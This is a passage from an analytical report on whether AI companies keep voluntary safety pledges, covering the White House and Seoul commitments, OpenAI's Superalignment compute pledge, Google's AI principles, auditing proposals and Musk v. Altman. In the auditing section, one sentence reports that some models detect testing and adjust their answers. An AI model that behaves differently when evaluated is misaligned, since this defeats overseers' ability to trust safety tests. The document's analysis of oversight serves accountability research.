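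The chapter admits that this account is partly speculation. Employees may also have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because the board never properly explained its charge that he was "not consistently candid". Their shares gave them a motive, but that doesn't show how much the motive influenced them. The argument about power is stronger, because the board would have been in the same position whatever the employees' reasons.

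Some of the remedies the chapter discusses are hostages in Williamson's sense, because drifting from the mission would cost the people who might push for it. A company could raise money with cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, making everyone else's shares worth less. It could issue bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Or it could give employees more shares after three years if it has met its safety targets. But few investors want such debt, someone has to measure safety, and a disaster may come long after the three years. The chapter concludes that if citizens think AI is a serious threat, they shouldn't leave it to private arrangements.

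Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, warn in a 2026 paper, whose abstract LexBlog reprints, against letting self-appointed guardians of a mission decide how much profit to give up for it. They find only one earlier case, at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, and say the guardians there hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. One failure is thin evidence about AI companies, but it's a fair warning that someone with the power to enforce a mission may use it badly.

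### Outside checks and auditing

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges voluntary commitments by the standards of a public institution. He grades six arrangements used, or proposed as models, for governing AI, from software used in criminal sentencing to the leading laboratories' pledges, and the pledges score worst. He rates them as failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience if something goes wrong, and whether the people affected can contest decisions. He rates them as "strained" on whether anyone can correct or stop the systems, and on whether decisions are made at the right level of government.

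Rost grades accountability by whether outsiders can see what a company does and whether some body can demand reasons and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise medical devices before their sale and can recall them afterwards, does all three and gets his highest grade. He writes that no outside body could do any of them when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. In the model's terms, the company's p was low and its L was zero.

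Rost assigned all the grades himself and says others should test them. He also can't tell how much the poor results are due to the pledges being voluntary and how much to the difficulty of overseeing such capable systems. He grades the design of the arrangements, so a company could keep every promise and still be part of an arrangement that fails. The British government's AI Security Institute gets worse grades than the companies for correcting AI systems because it can't compel anyone to change a model, while the companies can change their own.

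Auditing is meant to satisfy the first of Rost's conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check what the leading developers say about safety and security, using information the public can't see. They argue that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because some details should stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. Auditors would read internal records, interview staff, and examine both the models a company sells and how it uses its models internally. Because AI systems change quickly, a finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

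They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly the best current practice, and they want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company told them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Even a good audit today would therefore leave p below 1.

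An auditor who depends on the company for work also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some of the contributors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the assessors OpenAI later chose, so they have an interest in more such work. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to take its rules on independence seriously.

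Rost points out that some models can detect with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they are being tested, and adjust their answers. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. These problems limit what an auditor can conclude about a model's safety. They matter much less when the question is whether the company ran a test for 60 days, because the auditor can check that by asking staff and reading records. Auditing may therefore work better for checking whether a company kept its promises than for checking whether its models are safe.

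An audit by itself does not penalize a company for breaking a commitment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their contracts and settle how insurance covers AI risks. A company with a bad audit could then lose a contract or pay more for insurance.

### Conscience, criticism and law

The sceptics' model leaves out conscience. Williamson, who spent much of his career studying why people break agreements, thought that most people do what they say most of the time, without calculating whether it benefits them. A leader who would feel ashamed of breaking her word has a further reason to keep it, even if nobody would ever find out. In the invented example, the vague pledge with an auditor fell only $10 million short, and an ordinary sense of honour might easily make up the difference.

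Williamson was more interested in the exceptions, when the stakes are high and the parties can no longer rely on routine. A decent executive may resist a gain of $10 million but give in to one of $1 billion, especially if she can tell herself that a less careful company would otherwise win. And if the argument about drift is right, colleagues and suppliers may replace an executive who doesn't give in.

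A published pledge can also change a company's conduct by giving staff and critics something to cite. Nathan Calvin could accuse Anthropic of abandoning a commitment because the company had written it down. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature is in a stronger position if she can cite the company's own policy as well as her opinion. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, credits the old RSP with encouraging teamwork. The possibility of having to pause may have motivated staff, but no outsider was enforcing the policy. If he's right, unenforceable pledges sometimes do change how a company behaves.

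Voluntary policies have also served as models for laws, by Anthropic's account, and some of those laws now carry fines. A sceptic can answer that it's the laws that make companies comply, and that companies sometimes make pledges to avoid legislation. That may be true, but legislators can still more easily require what several companies already say they do, because those companies can hardly call it impossible.

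### Telling a sincere pledge from an empty one

We learn little from a company keeping a pledge if it gave up little by doing so, or if breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal. We learn more when p(L + R) was plainly less than G and the company kept its word anyway. Suppose a company promised, in an appendix that few people read, to test a model for 60 days. A rival launched on day 20, and records that came out years later showed that the company had still waited the full 60 days. A company that cared only about money would have released its model sooner. If the records showed instead that the company had stopped testing on day 21 and told nobody, the pledge was empty by then, though it may have been sincere when the company made it.

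Outsiders can judge a company's sincerity without waiting for old records by asking it to agree to a penalty in advance. Suppose it deposits $400 million with an independent trustee, who will give the money away if an auditor finds that the company cut the tests short. A company that fully intends to do the tests should expect to lose almost nothing, while one that intends to skip them and has an even chance of being caught should expect to lose $200 million. Agreeing is therefore good evidence of sincerity. Refusing is weaker evidence of insincerity, since an honest company might fear that the auditor would make a mistake or that 60 days of testing would turn out to be the wrong rule. The company could address the first worry with a right of appeal and the second by stating in advance which events would release it. If it still refused, it would have to explain why anyone should rely on its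 pledge.

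## How far companies have kept their commitments

A company's record of keeping its pledges would be a reason to rely on its next one, but that record is surprisingly hard to establish. Companies seldom publish what they did to meet a pledge, and many pledges leave it unclear what would count as keeping them. Researchers have nevertheless scored two sets of pledges that companies made to governments, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. A few individual pledges have also been debated enough that they can be traced from their original wording to the outcome.

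### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. (Technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House in September 2026.) Among other things, the companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to protect the models' weights from theft. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them.

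*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. It divided the text into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators, which covered storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the wording required, and none otherwise. The paper excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

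The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with four points, or 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments, partly for reasons that had little to do with how hard the companies tried.

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the figure |
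|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Companies may keep good security secret |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A reward scheme earned the second of two points only if it clearly covered AI systems |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every listed risk |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
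| Share information on risks | 53% | All 16 got a point for belonging to the same government consortium |
| Research risks to society | 55% | The wording is so broad that modest steps earned credit |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies with no such models scored automatically |

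Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is 17 per cent, as in Wang and colleagues' summary, or 22.9 per cent, as in their results. The difference is exactly what would result from scoring Palantir, a data company, at zero in one average and full marks in the other, and the paper lists it both ways.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Companies promised to publish something in only one of the eight commitments. Publishing a detailed description of an insider-threat programme might mainly help the insiders it is meant to stop. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, but at the time it let anyone download its main models, so it had no secret weights to guard once a model was released.

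The scores can also make a company look better than it should. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse material there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They had little choice, since nobody had said how much protection of children would be enough. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on only about three quarters of the points. The whole team then settled the rest, and it attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' wording.

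The 53 per cent figure is roughly the share of the commitments that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own publications, more than a year after most of them had signed. It isn't the share they kept, and it doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have been doing some of these things already. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done. If every signatory had kept such a page, critics would at least have had specific claims to dispute.

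### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had made further pledges at a summit in Seoul. The policy database AGORA reprints them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the dangers of its most capable models, decide at what point a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that point. If it couldn't, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

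That promise is strong, but its trigger is weak because each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments and others it trusts. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This was a much more modest duty, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. The companies expected their approaches to change, and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them.

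A month after the deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from 11 companies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the eleventh, the coding start-up Magic, had joined later. The list had no frameworks from the other six original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the companies' frameworks with the Seoul commitments and said that most of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met all of them. xAI's framework was still a draft. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the Midas Project's totals as six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

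In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, with NVIDIA the only addition since the earlier count. According to METR, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also found that eight of the 20 had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

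Some of the eight could say they had little to write about because they don't build frontier models, but they knew that when they signed. Mistral can hardly say this, since it sells its own large models. The deadline seems to have prompted other companies to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, several of them in the last days before the summit.

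### Good policies and obedient companies

A score for a company's safety framework measures the quality of the document, not the company's conduct. A company may have good safety practices despite a thin framework, or ignore an excellent one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and they based the criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle danger. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent, and the median was 18.

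These marks are very low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that had copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12 documents would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where a company could borrow practices from banks and airlines. The typical framework scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

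SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

The scorers marked companies down for writing "may" instead of "will". Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions, including whether to stop developing a model. A company can therefore comply perfectly with a poor framework. By July 2026 the leading companies had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

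Stelling and colleagues mention one clear failure to follow a framework. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. It published one in August. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it also published in August.

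Google DeepMind loosened its wording too. One of its thresholds had covered a model that could greatly speed up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced the figure and dates with a reference to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like these by either company. They suspect that the changes weakened the commitments, but they may be wrong, since a company can tighten its practice while simplifying its text. Still, both companies had promised in Seoul to explain changes, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its pledge to pause.

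### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [processing power] we've secured to date" to this work over the four years.

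The pledge specified an amount and a period, which most pledges don't, but it was still imprecise. OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders couldn't work out how much 20 per cent was. It also hadn't said how fast the team would get its share. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, for example, it had to give the team 20 by July 2027. At an even pace, it would have provided about four in the first ten months, but it could have provided almost none and still claimed to be on schedule.

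The team lasted only those ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never came close to giving it 20 per cent. These unnamed former colleagues may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike had said publicly.

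OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That summer, several US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. In August Altman replied on X that the company was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to research on controlling superintelligence. Altman later spoke of 20 per cent for "safety efforts", which could include checking next month's product or blocking rude requests. He also dropped the July 2023 limit, and the company has bought much more computing power since, so he may have promised a larger amount for a vaguer purpose. Without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computers, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept either promise.

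OpenAI didn't do what a recruit to the team in 2023 would have expected. A defender could say that the promise covered the work, which other groups continued, and that the four years aren't over. That defence only just fits the wording, and it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the figures.

### Google's list of refusals

Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. After this became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked for the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. A few resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract,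 and it let the contract expire in 2019.

Six days later Pichai published Google's AI principles, with a list of four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
3. technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
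4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's list of ruled-out uses was less than the staff had asked for. Pichai said that Google would go on working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It isn't clear that the list would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in a video isn't a weapon, but it might directly facilitate injury if someone uses the labels to choose a target. Pichai also wrote that the list might change as the company learned.

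Google seems to have given up potential business for its AI pledge while the pledge lasted. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certificates the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the whole list, so it no longer names anything it will refuse to build. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) gives the new principles as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The company now says it will use human oversight and "due diligence" to keep its work in line with human rights and international law, among other things.

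Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior executive, published the explanation the same day. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. This is a serious reason to help a democratic country's armed forces, but it is no reason to delete a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms, since a democracy presumably doesn't want such tools.

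Google publicly marked its change by adding a note to the top of Pichai's original post directing readers to the new principles, whereas OpenAI changed its founding post without notice. But like Anthropic, Google gave its staff no public warning before the change.

### When a safety report is late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the model its most intelligent, and made it available to paying subscribers immediately and to free users within a week.

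Google had made two relevant promises. At the White House in 2023, it committed to publishing reports, including safety test results, on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then available. Gemini 2.5 Pro certainly qualified. In Seoul, Google agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Neither commitment included a deadline for publication.

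Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. In fact, Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and several outside experts thought it too thin to be much use. A long technical report followed in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

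The complaint was about when Google told the public, but Google's answer deals with whether it tested the model, and nobody has shown that it didn't. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't help Google much, because the companies made no exception for experimental releases, and a model that anyone can use free of charge is public by any ordinary standard. A report on a model's dangers is also most useful before people start relying on the model. Google's critics therefore have the better reading of the promises' purpose, but they can't point to a missed deadline because the promises didn't set one. A commitment to publish "on or before the day anyone outside the company can use the model" would have prevented the dispute.

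### Kept, missed, withdrawn or impossible to check

| Pledge | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Original Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Ten kept it, at least in form; six missed it | It named a document and a date |
| Google: let the Maven contract lapse | Kept | Google could only renew it or not |
| xAI: share safety test results | Missed when Grok 4 came out | The launch had no model card |
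| Google: refuse four kinds of work | Openly withdrawn after more than six years | Google replaced the list and gave reasons |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of its compute for Superalignment | Missed as far as the team is concerned; the amount is impossible to check | OpenAI closed the team and hasn't shown how it used its computing power |
| Google: report on significant new models | Met late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; a breach is impossible to prove | The promise had no deadline |
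| White House signatories: protect model weights | Impossible to check for most | Few published evidence, some perhaps for good reason |

Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge to pause, as Google did with its list. Both promises were fairly definite, and each company dropped its promise when keeping it looked likely to become expensive.

Companies have a mixed record on precise pledges. They kept some, missed others and withdrew a few, and the pledges were precise enough to make the results visible. None of the vague pledges counts as missed, but that is hardly because companies tried harder to keep them. A pledge to be responsible doesn't specify what would break it. Aaronson and Moreno compared what Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek say about responsible AI with their technical documents and chatbots, and couldn't establish how the firms had put the language into practice.

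Vagueness also spares a company bad publicity. Google drew hostile headlines in 2025 when it withdrew its list of ruled-out AI uses, which had included weapons. A rival that had never ruled out weapons avoided such coverage because it had no promise to withdraw. Critics who want exact promises should probably give some credit to a company that made one and kept it for six years. Otherwise, lawyers at other companies will advise against making them.

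How much a pledge demands of a company seems to matter at least as much as its wording. Most companies kept the pledge to publish a document, which takes a few people a few months. OpenAI's pledge would have taken much of its scarcest resource, and Google's list kept it out of a growing market. The sceptics' model predicts this pattern, but two cases can't confirm it, and Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon bidding counts somewhat against it.

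The sample is also badly skewed. The disputes over Superalignment, Google's list and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well known because the companies broke their commitments or seemed to. Few people have heard that OpenAI appointed the extra nonprofit director it had promised California, and did so early. One can't conclude from the well-known cases that companies break most of their promises.

A broken pledge can also look as if it is being kept, and nobody knows how many do. Outsiders heard about the Superalignment team's shortage of processors because its leader resigned and spoke about it publicly. If he had stayed, or left quietly, OpenAI might still appear to be keeping the pledge.

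The studies of many companies avoid some of this because they score every signatory, whether or not anyone has complained. But a company can't break a commitment it hasn't made. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, didn't sign the Seoul pledge, so its deadline didn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues report that both did sign a Chinese set of safety commitments in December 2024, along with 15 other companies. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

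## Whether charity law can hold OpenAI to its founding mission

It would have been hard to sue Google for deleting its list of ruled-out uses, or OpenAI for keeping its Superalignment team short of processors, but OpenAI's founding mission may have stronger legal protection because OpenAI began as a charity. The law limits what the people who run a charity may do with its money and property, even if they sincerely change their minds about what it should do.

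### What the law protects, and who can sue

A charity's founders state its purpose in its founding documents, and everything the charity owns must serve that purpose. Its directors control the property but don't own it. They may sell a building, pay staff well or run a business to raise money, but they may not share out the profits among themselves or transfer the charity's property to private owners for less than it's worth. If a charity for sick children sells its hospital, the proceeds must still go to helping sick children.

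A donor can restrict a gift to a narrower purpose than the charity's own. If she gives a medical charity $1 million on condition that it spends the money on malaria research, the charity may hold the money in a charitable trust, a fund that the law reserves for that purpose. Without such a condition, the charity can normally spend the money on anything within its general purpose.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce these duties. If a man leaves money in trust for his granddaughter and the trustee spends it on himself, she can sue. A charity that helps the poor of a whole city has no such obvious claimant, and if every poor person could sue, the charity might spend more on lawyers than on helping them. American law therefore gives the job of enforcement mainly to state attorneys general. Others can sometimes have standing, the right to sue, such as one of the charity's directors or a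 donor who attached conditions to a gift, but members of the public usually don't.

OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed before its restructuring, cites a state law that makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. The law also covers charities incorporated elsewhere.

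OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, including the farmer in Kenya, so charity law gives her a better position than most theories of promising do. But she can't sue. She depends on the attorneys general of two American states to notice a problem and act on it, and she can't vote in the elections that choose them.

### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 its founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, one of the founders and an early donor, wanted control of the for-profit arm. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

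In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. In a December post, it argued that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and used its wealth for charitable work.

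Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan. She wanted to know whether the nonprofit would get fair value and keep control, and whether safety would still come before investors' returns.

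She had good reason to consider more than the price. A charity can usually sell an asset if it gets what the asset is worth. But the nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and controlling a leading developer is an unusually direct way to pursue that aim. If it had given up control for $100 billion, it could have funded a great deal of medical research but would have had no say over which models OpenAI released.

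On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In early May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also said at the time that it had decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. The reversal is the best evidence that charity law has restrained OpenAI, because the company gave up a plan it had publicly argued for.

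OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A special class of shares lets the Foundation choose the PBC's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

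The recapitalisation also removed the caps on profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, accepts that the Foundation gained from this, since it now has shares worth close to $200 billion and can start spending sooner. It could still lose a great deal in the long run. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If the company eventually paid out an amount V, the nonprofit would have received V minus $1 trillion. With 26 per cent of the shares, it does better under the new arrangement only if

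0.26V > V − $1 trillion, so V < about $1.35 trillion

From a payout of $1.2 trillion, the Foundation would get $312 billion instead of $200 billion. From $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion, leaving aside its right to extra shares. So the nonprofit gave up the most in the case where AI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which is also when a mission about sharing the benefits of AGI matters most. OpenAI could reply that it would never have raised enough money to become that rich without ordinary shares.

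### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million over several years, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024 rather than leave the matter to the attorneys general. His original claims included breach of contract. By the trial in April 2026, he had two claims against them, according to Jam Broadcasting's *What to know about the Elon Musk v Sam Altman trial*. One was breach of charitable trust, for allegedly using a charity's assets for private profit. The other was unjust enrichment, for allegedly gaining at the charity's expense in a way the law should reverse. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

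Musk asked for up to $150 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring.

Musk's case depended on showing that his donations came with conditions. He said that OpenAI's leaders had agreed with him in 2015 to run it as a nonprofit, that its incorporation papers recorded the agreement, and that the leaders reaffirmed it in later messages. In one of these, from 2017, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That is weak evidence of a promise, because Altman could favour the structure without committing to keep it.

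Musk's lawyers had stronger evidence about what happened to the nonprofit afterwards. They argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" from 2019, moving its staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary. They also argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and a jury could fairly wonder how a charity had produced such a fortune.

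OpenAI and Altman said they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They argued that he had supported a for-profit arm and objected only when he couldn't control it. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. He had also founded a competitor, xAI, the year before he sued. Sarah Eddy, one of the defence lawyers, told the jury that he had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

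Musk's motives and his rival company may make him a less sympathetic plaintiff, but they don't show that OpenAI treated its nonprofit properly. Eddy's argument was more relevant because it concerned whether he had any right to sue. Even if she was correct, a charity must still use unconditional gifts for its own stated purpose. An attorney general could therefore challenge OpenAI's use of its assets without showing that anyone had promised Musk anything.

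Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases, one on liability and one on remedies. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported that she also limited the jury to an advisory role, so the final decision was hers.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He couldn't rely on harms from before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second. Musk testified that he didn't grasp the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early work should have known far sooner.

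Musk's evidence that OpenAI had emptied out the nonprofit in 2019 helped OpenAI argue that he should have sued in 2020. But he would have had much less to complain about then, because the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and the profit caps were in place. A deadline like this makes it hard to challenge a gradual change, but it also protects defendants from a donor who waits to see how valuable the business becomes before objecting.

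On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim too late had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The jury and judge therefore did not decide whether OpenAI held Musk's money in a charitable trust, whether it broke such a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly, and they did not rule on the merits of OpenAI's restructuring.

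Musk announced that he would appeal. Someone who loses part of a federal case usually can't appeal until the rest is finished, so on 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. According to Mondaq, as of August 2026 she hadn't granted one and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. An xAI appeal reported that summer concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets. Musk's chances may not be good, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

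The rest of the case concerns competition law and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. A settlement could mean that no court answers the question about the charity.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The attorneys general weren't parties to Musk's case, and the finding that he had waited too long doesn't determine what they may do. Each had already agreed, in October 2025, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of undertakings. The details below come from California's memorandum, which Delaware's statement largely matches.

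| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds its special "Class N" shares | The nonprofit's board may decide to give up those shares |
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs its written approval to change it | Most of the same people sit on both boards |
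| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Where safety issues end and business ones begin |
| Safety and Security Committee | This nonprofit committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | The contract that gives the committee its approval right isn't public |
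| Directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more nonprofit director must stay off the PBC's board; most PBC directors must be independent | The PBC's board judges whether a director's outside interests matter |
| Resources | The PBC supplies the staff, technology and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit has to ask for them |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission, a cut in its own share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state | The memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto |
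| Reporting | The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior people meet the attorney general's office regularly | OpenAI decides what to put in the report |

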